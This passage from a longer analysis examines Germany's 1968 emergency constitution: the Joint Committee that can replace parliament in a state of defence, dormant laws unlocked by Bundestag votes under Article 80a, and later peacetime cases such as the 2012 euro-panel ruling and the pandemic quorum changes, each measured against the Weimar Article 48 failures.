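The federal government must also inform the committee about its plans for a state of defence. In its 1967 explanation, the government interpreted "plans" very broadly, to include the outlines of military and civilian alert plans, and promised a constant exchange of views. The duty to inform was meant to prevent legislators from having to vote on an emergency they knew nothing about. Article 53a adds that the ordinary right of the Bundestag and its committees to summon ministers is unaffected, so a minister cannot refuse to answer them because the Joint Committee already knows.

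Secrets shared with a small group can still leak. Franke notes that Karl Wienand, a Social Democrat who took part in Fallex 66, was later exposed as an informant for East German state security.

The 1967 draft gave the committee a bigger role in peacetime, including a vote on the government's decisions to raise the level of alert before a war. Article 80a of the final text leaves the corresponding votes to the full Bundestag.

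### Two conditions for replacing parliament

The committee can take over only if Germany is in a state of defence and the Bundestag cannot do its work. Each condition requires a separate vote.

Article 115a of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, in WIPO's English translation, defines a state of defence as an armed attack on German territory or the imminent threat of one. The Bundestag may declare it on the federal government's application and with the Bundesrat's consent. The declaration needs two thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, including a majority of all its members, which is at least 316 in a chamber of 630. If the situation demands immediate action and the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, the Joint Committee may make the declaration instead.

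The Bundestag keeps all its powers during a war as long as it can meet, so a declaration alone does not turn the committee into a legislature. To speed up lawmaking, the government sends urgent bills to both chambers at once, and they debate them together. The 1967 draft would have let a working Bundestag authorise the committee to pass laws in its place to save time, but the final text does not allow this.

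Under Article 115e, the committee itself must find that "insurmountable obstacles" prevent the Bundestag from meeting in time, or that the Bundestag has no quorum. The committee then takes the place of both chambers and exercises their powers as a single body. Besides passing laws, it can, for example, elect judges to the Constitutional Court or conduct a parliamentary inquiry.

The test concerns only the Bundestag, which is much easier to put out of action than the Bundesrat. The Bundestag needs more than half its members present for a quorum. In the Bundesrat, a single delegate can cast all the votes of a state, and Franke calculates that one delegate from each of the seven most populous states would make a quorum.

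### The majorities in numbers

Both the declaration and the finding that parliament cannot meet require two thirds of the votes cast in the committee, including the votes of at least 25 of its 48 members. If everyone present votes yes or no, the rule works as follows.

| Votes cast | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 30 | 25 | 6 |
| 37 | 25 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 13 |
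| 42 | 28 | 15 |
| 48 | 32 | 17 |

Up to 37 votes the minimum of 25 decides the matter, and above that the two-thirds rule does. (The government made the same calculation for 33 members in 1967 and got one case slightly wrong. It gave 17 votes as enough with 26 members present, but two thirds of 26 is more than 17.)

The minimum is based on the number of seats set by law, not the number of members who are alive, free or able to travel. The government's tricks with barred and absent deputies in March 1933 would not work here, because 25 people would still have to vote yes. But an attack could leave too few members to act, so the committee also has substitutes.

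If all 48 members take part, a government is unlikely to win either vote on its own. A coalition with 52 per cent of the Bundestag would have about 17 of the committee's 32 Bundestag seats. If the other 15 deputies opposed it, it would need 15 of the 16 state delegates. State governments differ in their party make-up, so in practice the coalition would have to persuade part of the opposition.

But if only the same 17 deputies and eight friendly state delegates reached the meeting, their 25 votes would be just enough to declare a state of defence and take over parliament's powers without any votes from the opposition.

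### When an attack counts as a declaration

A surprise attack might leave nobody able to vote, so Article 115a treats the declaration as made at the moment the attack began. This applies only if an armed attack on German territory, not just a threat of one, has started and the responsible federal bodies cannot make the declaration at once. The federal president announces the time of the attack as soon as circumstances permit.

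This is the only route into a state of defence that needs no vote, and it gives the executive some powers immediately. Command of the armed forces passes from the defence minister to the chancellor, and the federal government can give instructions to state governments. The government still cannot make laws by itself. Before the committee can legislate, it must meet and find, with at least 25 votes, that the Bundestag cannot meet.

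If the committee cannot meet either, nobody in Germany can pass a new federal law, and the government has to manage with the laws it already has. Other countries provided for this case. The 1967 Bundestag paper describes a Swedish amendment of 1965 that created a similar emergency parliament, the War Delegation, and let the king take over parliament's tasks if the delegation also failed. The West German drafters considered a fallback of this kind for years but left it out.

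### What the committee cannot do

The committee may not amend the Basic Law or suspend any part of it, so it cannot pass anything like the Enabling Act of 1933. It also cannot transfer sovereign powers to international bodies or redraw the borders of the states, since such changes are meant to last.

Most basic rights stay as they are. A law for a state of defence may settle compensation for seized property provisionally. Police can normally hold someone without a judge's decision only until the end of the day after arrest, but the law may extend this to up to four days if no judge could act in time. The government justified the longer period by saying that courts and roads might be out of action.

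Article 115g forbids anyone to interfere with the Constitutional Court's position or work. The committee can change the law on the court only if the court agrees that it needs the change to keep functioning. Until such a law exists, the judges may take the necessary measures themselves. The government acknowledged in 1967 that letting a court regulate its own procedure was foreign to German law, but thought it justified for this purpose.

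Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence. If its term would expire during the emergency, it continues until six months after the emergency ends. The same extension applies to the state parliaments and the judges of the Constitutional Court, while the federal president stays in office until nine months after the emergency ends.

The committee can fill a vacancy in the chancellor's office with 25 votes, on a proposal from the president. To remove a sitting chancellor, it has to elect a successor with two thirds of its members, which is 32 votes. The 1967 draft required only a simple majority, so 17 people could have replaced the head of government during a war. The higher threshold protects a chancellor elected by the full Bundestag, but it also makes the committee a weaker check on the chancellor than the Bundestag, which can elect a successor with a simple majority of its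 members.

Under Article 115l, the Bundestag can repeal the committee's laws at any time with the consent of the Bundesrat. Together they can also cancel other measures that the committee or the government has taken against the danger, and declare the state of defence over. They must end it without delay once the conditions for it no longer exist. The Bundesrat can require the Bundestag to vote on the matter, so a Bundestag majority cannot ignore the question.

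Ending the emergency is deliberately easier than declaring it. Repeal takes a simple majority of the votes cast, so if only the quorum of 316 deputies is present, 159 votes are enough, whereas a declaration would need all 316. The Bundestag's right of repeal is formally narrower than the Reichstag's was, because the Reichstag could act without the second chamber. But it is more effective in practice, because no president can respond to a repeal vote by dissolving parliament.

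Under Article 115k, the committee's laws expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends, even if nobody repeals them. Older laws that conflict with them are suspended in the meantime and then apply again, with no new vote in parliament. Special rules on sharing tax revenue can last longer, until the end of the second financial year after the emergency.

### The design against the Weimar failure points

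Measured against the six weaknesses of Article 48, the 1968 amendments do well on most and leave something open on each.

| Weimar failure point | Answer in 1968 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One person judged and acted | The government applies, legislators declare, the government acts | The committee decides whether it may replace parliament |
| The emergency was undefined | An armed attack on German territory, or the imminent threat of one | What counts as imminent |
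| There was no time limit | The committee's laws lapse six months after the emergency | No date ends the emergency itself |
| The president could dissolve the body that checked him | No dissolution during a state of defence | Voters cannot replace the Bundestag either |
| Decrees replaced ordinary lawmaking | No decree power that bypasses legislators | The committee can pass laws on almost any subject |
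| The courts deferred | The Constitutional Court keeps its powers and judges | Judges may still choose to defer |

The definition of the emergency is the biggest improvement. Nobody could plausibly call a budget deficit an armed attack. Officials could still exaggerate a threat from abroad, and with secret intelligence they might get away with it for a time, but they would have to convince two thirds of a body that includes the opposition.

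The weakest part is the lack of a fixed time limit. A state of defence continues until it is ended, so its opponents need a majority to stop it, as they did under Article 48. A rule that it lapses after, say, three months unless the Bundestag renews it would have shifted that burden to its supporters. The argument against such a rule is that an enemy might prevent the renewal vote and so end the emergency while the war went on. The drafters relied instead on a duty to end the emergency once its conditions no longer hold. According to the 1967 Bundestag paper, they worded this duty so that the Constitutional Court could enforce it.

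The amendments also depend on a willing majority even more than Article 48 did. A parliament like the Reichstag of July 1932, with its Nazi and Communist majority, could refuse to declare a state of defence however serious the threat, and the hostile parties would hold the same share of the Joint Committee's Bundestag seats as they did in the Bundestag itself. With such a parliament, only an actual attack would bring the emergency rules into force, and even then the committee might not agree to pass any laws. The drafters accepted this drawback of the two-thirds rule because they preferred deadlock to emergency powers supported by only one side.

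### Can the committee be trusted to judge parliament's absence?

The main objection to the design is that the committee gives itself power. If it decides that the Bundestag cannot meet, it takes over the Bundestag's role. Weimar presidents could give themselves power in a similar way.

The wording leaves room for abuse, because parliament only has to be unable to meet *in time*. Suppose deputies could assemble in three days, but the government says it needs a law tonight. Whether the Bundestag is unavailable then depends on whether the law can wait, and the government will usually know most about that. The government also controls much of the transport, the communications and the bunker. It could make a meeting of the Bundestag harder without openly forbidding one, or bring its supporters on the committee to safety first, and the 25 votes mentioned above would then be enough.

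Somebody has to decide whether the Bundestag can meet, and an absent Bundestag cannot do it. Giving the decision to the president would repeat the mistake of Weimar's Article 48. If the government decided, it would be judging whether to free itself from parliamentary control. A court might be as scattered as the Bundestag, and it has no special knowledge of which members can travel. The committee is at least made up of legislators from all the larger parties, chosen before anyone knew what the crisis would be.

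Its finding is also easier to disprove than a claim about public order. If 316 deputies gather in a hall, the Bundestag visibly has a quorum. They can then repeal the committee's laws with the consent of the Bundesrat, and nobody can dissolve the Bundestag to stop them. In the meantime, the Constitutional Court can hear a complaint. The court has since shown that it scrutinizes small substitutes for parliament: in 2012 it ruled against a nine-member panel that was to take decisions for the whole Bundestag.

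This reply is convincing for a crisis that lasts weeks, when deputies have time to reach each other and object, but much less so for one that is over in a day. By the time 316 deputies have assembled, the committee may have approved something that no repeal can reverse, such as the use of nuclear weapons, which it had to consider in the bunker in 1966. The drafters could have reduced this risk by requiring some opposition votes for the finding or a minimum number of attempts to convene the Bundestag, but they did neither.

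Nobody knows how the committee would behave, because Germany has never declared a state of defence. The only trial of the idea described here took place two years before it became law and assumed that the Bundestag was absent. Benda warned in 1965 that such a complicated procedure could work only if legislators practised it in peacetime, as soldiers and civil defence staff practise theirs. The Bundestag has described the committee as little known, with virtually no peacetime functions.

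## Laws passed in advance and unlocked by a vote

The Joint Committee has no role while the Bundestag can meet. In the more likely case that the Bundestag can meet during a crisis, the 1968 amendments rely on laws that lie dormant until it unlocks them by a vote under Article 80a. These laws are less well known than the committee, but they are a closer model for a legislature that wants to authorise emergency orders in advance.

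The Bundestag's research service explains in *Das Notstandsrecht im Lichte des Krieges in der Ukraine* (2023) that such a statute is valid law from the start but changes nothing for citizens while it stays locked. A single sentence in the statute locks it by allowing its application only in accordance with Article 80a.

West Germany had similar laws before 1968, but the government could activate them by its own finding that an emergency existed. The legal committee's 1968 report lists such provisions in acts on requisition, conscription, transport, food and the economy. The government would have both judged whether there was an emergency and used the powers, as the Weimar president did. Article 80a gave that judgment to parliament.

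### What lies dormant

The main dormant statutes cover transport, labour, the economy and civil protection. Under the economic act, the government can direct the supply of goods and services needed for defence, so that shortages do not push trade onto the black market. Under the labour act, it can keep enough people working in vital production and transport. The Basic Law allows the authorities to assign men liable for military service to civilian jobs for this purpose, and to stop workers of either sex from quitting.

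Ministries have also written some of the detailed regulations in advance, for roads, railways, shipping, aviation, electricity and fuel. These, too, can be used only after a vote. A haulier or a power company can therefore look up today what the government could demand in a crisis.

The Bundestag decides which laws to lock. The legal committee thought the government could order harmless preparations without a second vote. It wanted the lock for measures that cut deeply into personal freedom or could cause alarm at home or abroad. The constitution requires the lock for one type of measure, compulsory civilian work before a state of defence, so an ordinary majority cannot remove that lock by changing a statute.

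### Three ways to unlock them

A state of defence unlocks all of these laws automatically. Short of that, Article 80a offers three routes.

| Route | Who decides | What it unlocks | How the Bundestag can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of tension | Bundestag, two thirds of votes cast | Every locked law | Simple majority |
| Special consent | Bundestag, simple majority (two thirds for compulsory civilian work) | Only the provisions it names | Simple majority |
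| Alliance decision | An alliance body such as the NATO council, with the federal government's approval | Only what the alliance decision provides for | Majority of all members |

The Bundesrat has no vote on any of these routes. Only the government can request a state of defence, but most commentators hold that a state of tension can also begin with a motion from within the Bundestag.

The constitution does not define a state of tension. The legal committee described it as a period of heightened international tension in which Germany must increase its readiness for defence. Commentators cited by the research service require a considerable probability of an armed attack on Germany, whereas declaring a state of defence before an attack requires near certainty. Long-standing hostility like the Cold War is not enough. The constitutional lawyer Klaus Stern concluded that nobody can define the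 necessary degree of threat and that somebody has to decide it.

This is uncomfortably close to the undefined emergency of Article 48. The Constitutional Court would probably intervene only in cases of clear abuse, because it treats a forecast about a foreign crisis as a political judgment. The two-thirds majority therefore has to make up for the vague wording. It is a reasonable safeguard as long as the opposition holds more than a third of the seats, but a poor one under a coalition as large as that of 1968.

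Special consent allows the Bundestag to release powers a few at a time. Supporters of this route value it because it is flexible and attracts little attention, since nobody has to proclaim a national emergency to activate a regulation on fuel. Legal scholars disagree about whether a government with a simple majority could obtain consent for one law after another until it had unlocked nearly everything. If it could, the two-thirds rule would protect little beyond the provisions on compulsory work. Most commentators also accept a lower level of threat for special consent than for a state of tension.

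The alliance route gives the executive the most freedom. NATO's council acts unanimously and Germany's ambassador follows instructions from Berlin, so the German government takes part in the decision that permits it to use the locked laws. The cabinet must still make a separate decision. Germany used no emergency law when the council formally found in October 2001 that the attacks of 11 September fell under NATO's mutual defence clause. The most intrusive provisions, including restrictions on basic rights, still require a vote in the Bundestag.

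The legal committee opposed letting the Bundestag revoke measures taken under an alliance decision, because allies could not rely on a government whose parliament might cancel its commitments at any moment. The final text gives the Bundestag this right anyway, but revocation requires a majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against it.

### Ending a state of tension

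Article 80a sets no end date for a state of tension. The legal committee considered making one lapse after four weeks unless the Bundestag extended it, but decided that monthly debates on the international situation would not make a crisis easier to manage or end. It preferred to let the Bundestag end the state of tension at any time by simple majority. The Bundestag can also leave it in place and demand the repeal of a single measure. That demand binds the government, whereas a parliamentary resolution on government policy normally has only political weight.

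Under the committee's solution, opponents must act to end the state of tension, as they had to under Article 48. If all 630 deputies vote, a declaration needs 420 votes and a motion to end the state of tension needs 316. A state of tension declared with the minimum 420 votes could therefore continue after a quarter of its supporters had changed their minds. A monthly vote with the original two-thirds requirement would have ended it once a single supporter changed sides. The objection about repeated debates seems weak for powers as severe as forced labour, although holding the vote less often than every four weeks might have answered it.

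### The food law from dormancy to lapse

The current law on food emergencies dates from 2017 and replaced two older acts, one for military crises and one for civilian ones. The German government explained its reasons in the bill it sent to the Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung des Rechts zur Sicherstellung der Ernährung* (2017). *Verankerung der Ernährungssicherstellung in Krisenzeiten* (2025), a paper by the research service, quotes the central provisions as they now stand.

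Most of the law does not apply in normal times, but some preparatory powers do. With the Bundesrat's consent, the authorities can make food companies report information or keep stocks.

Suppose relations with a hostile state collapse and the Bundestag declares a state of tension. Before anyone can ration bread, the federal government must also find that the supply of essential food is seriously at risk in large parts of Germany, and that the market cannot solve the problem in time or at a proportionate cost without state intervention.

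After the second finding, the food ministry can issue regulations on eight listed subjects. It can ration food, set prices, seize stocks, control the use of machinery and fuel, and order businesses to open, close or change what they produce. Under the bill, a regulation lasting up to six months does not need the Bundesrat's consent, but an extension beyond six months does.

Writing regulations takes time, so the bill also lets local authorities give direct orders in the meantime. They must choose the measure that burdens people least and withdraw their orders once a regulation covers the same matter. A company can challenge an order in court, but it has to comply while the case is pending.

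The government must declare the food crisis over as soon as the conditions no longer exist, and the authorities must then lift every measure without delay. The law remains in place but becomes dormant again. If the government waits too long, the Bundestag can use Article 80a to have the measures revoked.

The government can also declare a food crisis without a Bundestag vote if the cause is a natural disaster, a very serious accident, sabotage, an economic crisis or a comparable event. The special right of revocation in Article 80a does not apply, because the measures do not depend on that article. To end them, parliament would have to change the law or put political pressure on ministers. Acting without a vote is defensible in a flood, when supermarkets may be empty within days. But it means that the civilian half of the law works like the laws before 1968, because the government both decides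 whether there is an emergency and uses the powers.

### Drawer decrees and open delegation

Parliament passes dormant statutes by the normal procedure, and anyone can read them. For this reason, the research service rejects the implication of secrecy in "drawer laws", a name Germans sometimes use for them.

A government can also draft emergency decrees in advance and leave them unsigned. Since the Eisenhower administration, for example, US officials have drafted presidential emergency action documents, which are classified orders that a president could sign in a crisis. They save as much drafting time as a dormant law, but no legislature has debated them, and the people who would have to obey them cannot point out mistakes beforehand. The 1965 proposal to have the Joint Committee discuss emergency bills in advance fell between the two models.

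Open-ended delegation has the opposite problem, because parliament votes in public but on a text that leaves the content to the government. The Enabling Act of 1933 is the extreme case. Article 80 of the Basic Law requires any law that authorises regulations, dormant or not, to specify the "content, purpose and scope" of the authority (WIPO's translation).

Laws passed in advance differ from delegation only in degree. The food law's eight subjects cover almost everything a food company does, and the ministry will write the details during the crisis. A mill owner can learn from the statute that the ministry may set the price of flour or close the mill, but not what the price would be or how long the mill would stay closed. Parliament has settled in advance only that the power is limited to food.

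The legal committee wanted the Bundestag to debate severe measures under normal conditions and still decide whether to use them. This suits legislators, who are good at deciding, over months, whether the state should be able to force a nurse to stay in her job. In an emergency they may have only a day, but they face a narrower question about the facts.

### Old texts and broad declarations

Laws written for a future crisis become outdated without anyone noticing, because nobody uses them. In 2023 some of the German supply laws still dated from the 1960s, and the interior ministry was leading a revision of them all. In 2011 the federal audit office had already found fundamental weaknesses in the food laws. It told the food ministry to work out realistic scenarios, then fit the rules and stockpiles to them.

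The government responded in 2017 by specifying less in advance. An older regulation had required the authorities to store ration documents. According to the government's bill, experience with them showed that it made no sense to fix such details before anyone knew what the crisis would be. Dropping the stored documents was sensible, but it meant that parliament had not debated the details left open. Anyone drafting dormant powers over AI would face a sharper version of this tradeoff, since the technology changes much faster than the food supply.

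Procedure is an obstacle as well as age. Even in a state of defence, requisition law requires officials to try the open market before they seize property, to pay compensation and to serve a formal notice. If they need a truck, they may hand the notice to its driver. The defence ministry considers the supply laws less useful to the armed forces than people tend to assume in public debate. Critics who fear that these laws could lead to dictatorship and officers who hope for quick supplies may both be overestimating them.

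A broader problem is that a declaration made for one purpose has many other consequences. Whatever prompted it, a state of tension unlocks the laws on transport, labour and the economy together. It also revives conscription, which Germany suspended in 2011, and expands what soldiers may do inside the country. Special consent avoids only some of these consequences. The food law, for instance, refers to a state of tension but not to special consent. The soldiers' additional powers under Article 87a also depend on a declared state of tension or defence.

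Deputies must also consider how other countries would interpret a declaration. In its 2023 analysis of the war in Ukraine, the research service warned that news of Germany activating its emergency constitution for the first time might do more harm than unlocking a few supply laws would do good. A vote intended as a precaution could make an adversary expect war. As of 2023, the Bundestag had never used either of its routes under Article 80a, so there were no precedents or court rulings to show how they work in practice.

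### Sabotage, drones and cyberattacks

These problems came up again in the autumn of 2025, after a series of drone sightings over German airports and military sites. Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democratic member of the Bundestag, suggested declaring a state of tension, partly to give the armed forces clear authority to deal with drones. In a state of tension, Article 87a lets soldiers protect civilian property as far as their defence mission requires, and the authorities may also have them support the police in protecting it.

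Article 80a fits such incidents badly. Most commentators understand its threshold to be a considerable probability of armed attack. Drones over an airport, a cut cable or an intrusion into a hospital's computers might be preparations for an attack, but they might equally be a substitute for one, chosen because they stay below that threshold. Establishing who was responsible can also take months. And the remedy would be far too large, because if the Bundestag invoked the article to clarify who may shoot down a drone, it would also revive conscription.

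The government proposed a narrower reform. It would change the Aviation Security Act, an ordinary statute, so that soldiers could use force against dangerous drones when the police need help. This solves the problem of an overly broad declaration, but it also creates a standing power that can be used without a Bundestag vote each time.

A similar change to the food law in 2017 had already made sabotage a separate ground for emergency measures, again on the government's finding alone. Such reforms are easier to pass than a constitutional amendment. But if they multiply, Article 80a will govern only the approach to a conventional war, and the government alone will decide when to unlock emergency powers in the more probable emergencies.

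Alternatively, the Bundestag could vote on whether a lesser, clearly defined condition has been met, such as a sustained campaign of sabotage, and the vote would unlock only a short list of powers. Special consent could already serve this purpose in part, because most commentators require less evidence of a coming attack for it. Germany had made no such change to its constitution by the spring of 2026. The Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt's edition of the *Grundgesetz für die Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), current to March of that year, dates the latest amendment, which concerned public borrowing, to 22 March 2025.

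## Small committees and fast decisions outside war

Germany has never used the Joint Committee, but it has had to decide several times whether a smaller or faster body should handle an urgent peacetime matter. In 2011 the Bundestag gave nine of its members power over euro rescue measures. In 2020 the Bundestag's president proposed an emergency parliament for the pandemic. The Constitutional Court lets the government send soldiers abroad in an emergency and involve parliament afterwards. These cases, together with the emergency committees of Sweden and some German states, are the best evidence on whether the 1968 design could work outside war.

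### Nine deputies for the euro crisis

During the European debt crisis, the euro states set up a rescue fund, the European Financial Stability Facility, which borrowed on the markets with guarantees from its members. Germany guaranteed up to 211 billion euros. The German representative could agree to a rescue measure only if the Bundestag had approved it. A law of October 2011 transferred this power of approval to a special panel in cases of "particular urgency or confidentiality".

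According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 28 February 2012* (2012), the law called for the smallest panel that could give every parliamentary group a seat and preserve their relative strengths, which meant nine members, all from the 41-member budget committee. The law presumed urgency or secrecy for three measures meant to stop a crisis spreading between countries: precautionary credit lines, loans to rescue banks, and purchases of government bonds from investors on the secondary market. For most other measures, the government could assert that urgency or secrecy applied. A majority of the panel could reject that claim and pass the matter to a larger body, but the full Bundestag could not take a decision back from the panel. The government could also share information only with the panel for as long as the reasons for secrecy lasted.

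The Bundestag elected the nine members unanimously on 26 October 2011. The next day two other deputies sued, and the Court barred the panel from acting until it ruled on the case.

The government argued that a financial crisis could spread within days or even hours. The yield on Italian bonds had risen by almost one per cent in a single day. The government also doubted that the Bundestag's 620 deputies, or even the 41 on its budget committee, could keep a rescue secret. The two deputies replied that both bodies could meet at short notice and that the Bundestag already had rules for handling classified documents.

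The judges unanimously ruled mostly in the deputies' favor. Every deputy represents the whole people, so parliament may exclude some of them from a decision only for a reason of constitutional weight, and only as far as necessary. The panel excluded 611 of the 620 deputies. The Court added that a smaller body needs a stronger justification because it excludes more members.

The Court rejected the argument from urgency entirely. The argument could succeed only if a measure would miss its purpose if the full Bundestag dealt with it, the panel had to be this small, and the measure would take effect straight after the vote. None of the fund's measures met all three conditions, since each required preparations by the applicant country and the fund. Nor had anyone explained why the nine-member panel could meet so much sooner than the 41-member budget committee. The panel had no substitutes, so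 a few absences could have left it without a quorum. The budget committee had a substitute for every member and needed only 21 people present. If the full Bundestag really could not meet in time, the Court thought, the budget committee was the body to consider.

Secrecy was a better argument, but only for one measure. Existing rules bind every deputy to secrecy and make a breach a crime. That is normally enough, but not when even the existence of a debate in parliament must stay secret. The finance minister convinced the judges that this was true of secondary-market bond purchases, because news of a plan to buy would defeat it. The panel therefore kept its power over these purchases. It lost its power over credit lines, which begin with an application that a country can hardly hide, and over bank loans, which the fund offered only after two attempts to find capital elsewhere had failed.

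The Court also rejected the legal presumption of urgency or secrecy, because it turned an exception into the rule and left the panel's own majority to check its use. Once the reasons for secrecy had passed, the government had to inform the whole Bundestag without waiting for a request.

The ruling does not cast doubt on the Joint Committee, which the Federal Constitutional Court listed among the bodies that the constitution itself allows to act for the Bundestag. The court did not decide whether an ordinary statute can create other such bodies. German legislators who wanted a small committee for a new type of emergency could therefore be confident it was constitutional only if they amended the constitution or gave the committee a task as narrow as secret bond purchases.

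### An emergency parliament for the pandemic

On 25 March 2020 the Bundestag met to pass its first large package of pandemic laws. Only about a third of its 709 members could sit in the chamber at once, and members voted in the foyers. Chancellor Angela Merkel was in quarantine. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reported that the usual week of sittings had shrunk to one day of debate. That day the deputies amended the infection law and approved about 156 billion euros of new borrowing, which required a majority of all members.

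They also lowered their quorum from more than half of the members (355) to more than a quarter (178). Rickes (2021) explains in *Adaptations to the exercise of constitutional duties by Parliaments* that the new Rule 126a was at first meant to last until 30 September 2020.

Wolfgang Schäuble, the president of the Bundestag, was not sure this would be enough. *COVID-19 Is a Severe Test for Germany’s Postwar Constitution* (Stelzenmüller and Denney, 2020) describes a letter in which he asked the leaders of all six party groups to consider virtual sittings or an emergency committee modelled on the Joint Committee. Either would have required a constitutional amendment. Schäuble preferred the committee because a small group meeting in person could still deliberate.

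A draft in an unsigned note from the Bundestag's administration would have let the committee replace the Bundestag if an epidemic, a disaster or a threat to the democratic order created "insurmountable obstacles" to a timely meeting, or if the Bundestag lacked a quorum. The committee's membership would have reflected the strength of the party groups, and it would have met in secret. The draft kept the 1968 test for when parliament cannot act but extended the emergencies covered far beyond armed attack.

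The party groups refused, pointing out that the Bundestag was clearly able to work, since it had just passed an enormous package quickly and almost unanimously. Sven Jürgensen and Frederik Orlowski defend the refusal in *Critique and Crisis* (Verfassungsblog, 2020), adding that a crisis is the wrong time for major constitutional change, especially for limits on parliament that would be hard to undo. According to Becker (2021), most legal scholars also opposed the idea at first.

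The constitutional lawyer Sophie Schönberger made a more basic objection in a paper for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a political foundation. The drafters of 1968 had imagined a war in which bombed roads kept deputies from reaching the capital and plans had to be hidden from an enemy. In the pandemic, the roads were open and there was no enemy to hide plans from. The danger was infection when people met in person, and a committee would also have to meet in person. She thought the Bundestag had been right to reduce the number of people present and keep its sittings public.

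A lower quorum also avoids the problem of the euro panel, because any deputy who can attend may still speak and vote. But with 178 deputies present, 90 votes could pass an ordinary law, and those 178 might not reflect the balance of the parties. If one group were in quarantine, the majority could change. In 2020 the parties dealt with this by pairing, an informal agreement under which one side keeps members away to match the other side's absences. A committee with proportional seats and substitutes would not depend on such an agreement.

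The mass absences did not occur, at least in the first months. The far-right Alternative for Germany cited this in a 2020 Bundestag motion to restore the old quorum early. The Bundestag instead kept extending the rule, though each extension required a new vote. According to Schnieder, Schieder and colleagues (2021), a December 2020 extension ran to the end of March 2021, by which time the governing parties were asking for another change.

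### What the infection law gave to ministers

While the deputies were protecting their ability to meet, they also gave the health ministry considerable power. The revised Infection Protection Act let the Bundestag declare an "epidemic situation of national significance". The ministry could then order health checks at the borders, recruit medical staff and issue regulations to keep the health system running, including some that departed from other health statutes.

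The mechanism resembles the dormant laws under Article 80a, because parliament wrote the powers down and a vote activated them. Froese, in *Judicial Restraint or Activism?*, calls the provision a kind of emergency clause, though one that left basic rights and the constitution's other requirements in force.

Several constitutional lawyers thought it went too far. According to Stelzenmüller and Denney, Klaus Ferdinand Gärditz and Florian Meinel argued that the Bundestag had created a state of emergency by ordinary statute and so lowered the constitution's threshold for exceptional powers. Gärditz and Meinel also thought that letting a ministry depart from so many statutes broke Article 80's limits on delegation. Christoph Möllers found the powers too broad and vague, and objected to their concentration in one ministry.

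Deputies had already improved the text. The first draft by the health minister, Jens Spahn, would have let his ministry decide when the emergency began and ended. The final version gave this decision to the Bundestag and limited the new powers to 12 months. These changes addressed one Weimar failure point, letting the same person judge the emergency and act on it, and put a time limit on another. They did little to narrow the powers.

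Gärditz and Meinel noted that the Bundestag had passed the law, and everything else that month, remarkably fast. Parliament's ability to act within days weakened the argument that the need for speed justified letting a ministry depart from statutes on its own. Schäuble's committee would not have helped, because the Bundestag was present and itself voted for the delegation.

Judicial review did not make up for this. In November 2021 the Constitutional Court dismissed complaints against that spring's curfews and limits on social contact. Froese reports that critics accused the Court of leaving the legislature so much room that even severe restrictions of rights faced no effective limit. Those measures were in a federal statute, which partly explains the Court's restraint. It has been much stricter when a government acts before parliament has voted.

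### Soldiers first, parliament promptly afterwards

Since a 1994 ruling, the Court has required the Bundestag to approve every deployment of armed German forces abroad, normally in advance. It allows an exception for imminent danger, which it explained in a case about a rescue mission in Libya.

On 26 February 2011, as Libya slid into civil war, two German military aircraft landed near an oil field at Nafurah and flew 132 people to Crete, 22 of them German. Twenty armed soldiers guarded the operation. The foreign minister had phoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the evening before. The government never asked parliament for a vote, arguing that the mission was humanitarian, and the Greens took the government to court.

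In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015), the judges rejected the government's argument. The soldiers had orders to repel attacks in a country at war with itself, so this was an armed deployment whatever its purpose. The rule for such cases runs as follows:

1. In imminent danger the government may order the deployment alone. The order is fully valid, and a later refusal by the Bundestag does not make it unlawful from the start.
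2. The government must involve the Bundestag immediately, and the deployment may continue only if the Bundestag approves it as soon as possible.
3. If the Bundestag refuses, the government must end the deployment and bring the soldiers home.
4. The Court reviews in full whether the danger was imminent, on the facts known to the government at the time. The government has discretion only over whether the mission is politically and militarily sensible.
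5. If the mission ends before the Bundestag could have voted, no vote is necessary. The government must still promptly give all deputies, normally in writing, its reasons and an account of what happened.

The judges insisted on full review because a government free to decide what counts as "imminent" could turn the exception into the normal procedure. Deputies would then vote after soldiers were already in the field, when it would be hard to refuse.

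This arrangement restricts the executive much more than Article 48 did, because a chancellor who has sent troops needs a majority to keep them there, whereas a Weimar president's opponents needed a majority to stop him. A court can also examine a claim of imminent danger more easily than a claim of a threat to "public safety and order".

The Libya case also shows the limits. The Greens lost because the evacuation was over within an afternoon, which left the Bundestag nothing to decide. Both sides accepted that the danger had been imminent, so the Court never had to apply its strict standard to the facts. It ruled more than four years after the evacuation. For a short operation, the remaining control is political. Deputies can question ministers, debate the mission or, in the extreme case, replace the chancellor. A government that wants to avoid a vote has some reason to prefer short operations.

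### Emergency committees in the German states and Sweden

Some German state constitutions provide for disasters that the Basic Law's Joint Committee does not cover. Lenz (2021), in *Notparlament in die Verfassung*, sorts the state constitutions roughly into three groups. Some have no useful provisions for a parliament that cannot act. In others, including those of North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse, the state government takes over lawmaking and parliamentary bodies have only a supporting role. Those of Baden-Württemberg (Article 62) and Saxony give parliament's powers to a committee that reflects the majorities in the full chamber.

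Baden-Württemberg's committee covers natural disasters and very serious accidents as well as threats to the democratic order. The president of the state parliament determines that the emergency exists, which is quick but puts a lot of trust in one politician.

Schleswig-Holstein drafted a bill to create its own committee during the pandemic, and 68 of the 73 members of its parliament supported it. The drafters, evidently nervous about the committee, wanted the state's constitutional court to confirm the emergency within a day, the committee to reconfirm it by a two-thirds vote at the start of each sitting, and the provision to expire at the end of 2023. Lenz objected that the court might be no more able to function in a disaster than parliament, and the court itself was also critical. Lenz added that the opposition could shut the committee down at any sitting by withholding its votes, even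 if parliament still could not meet.

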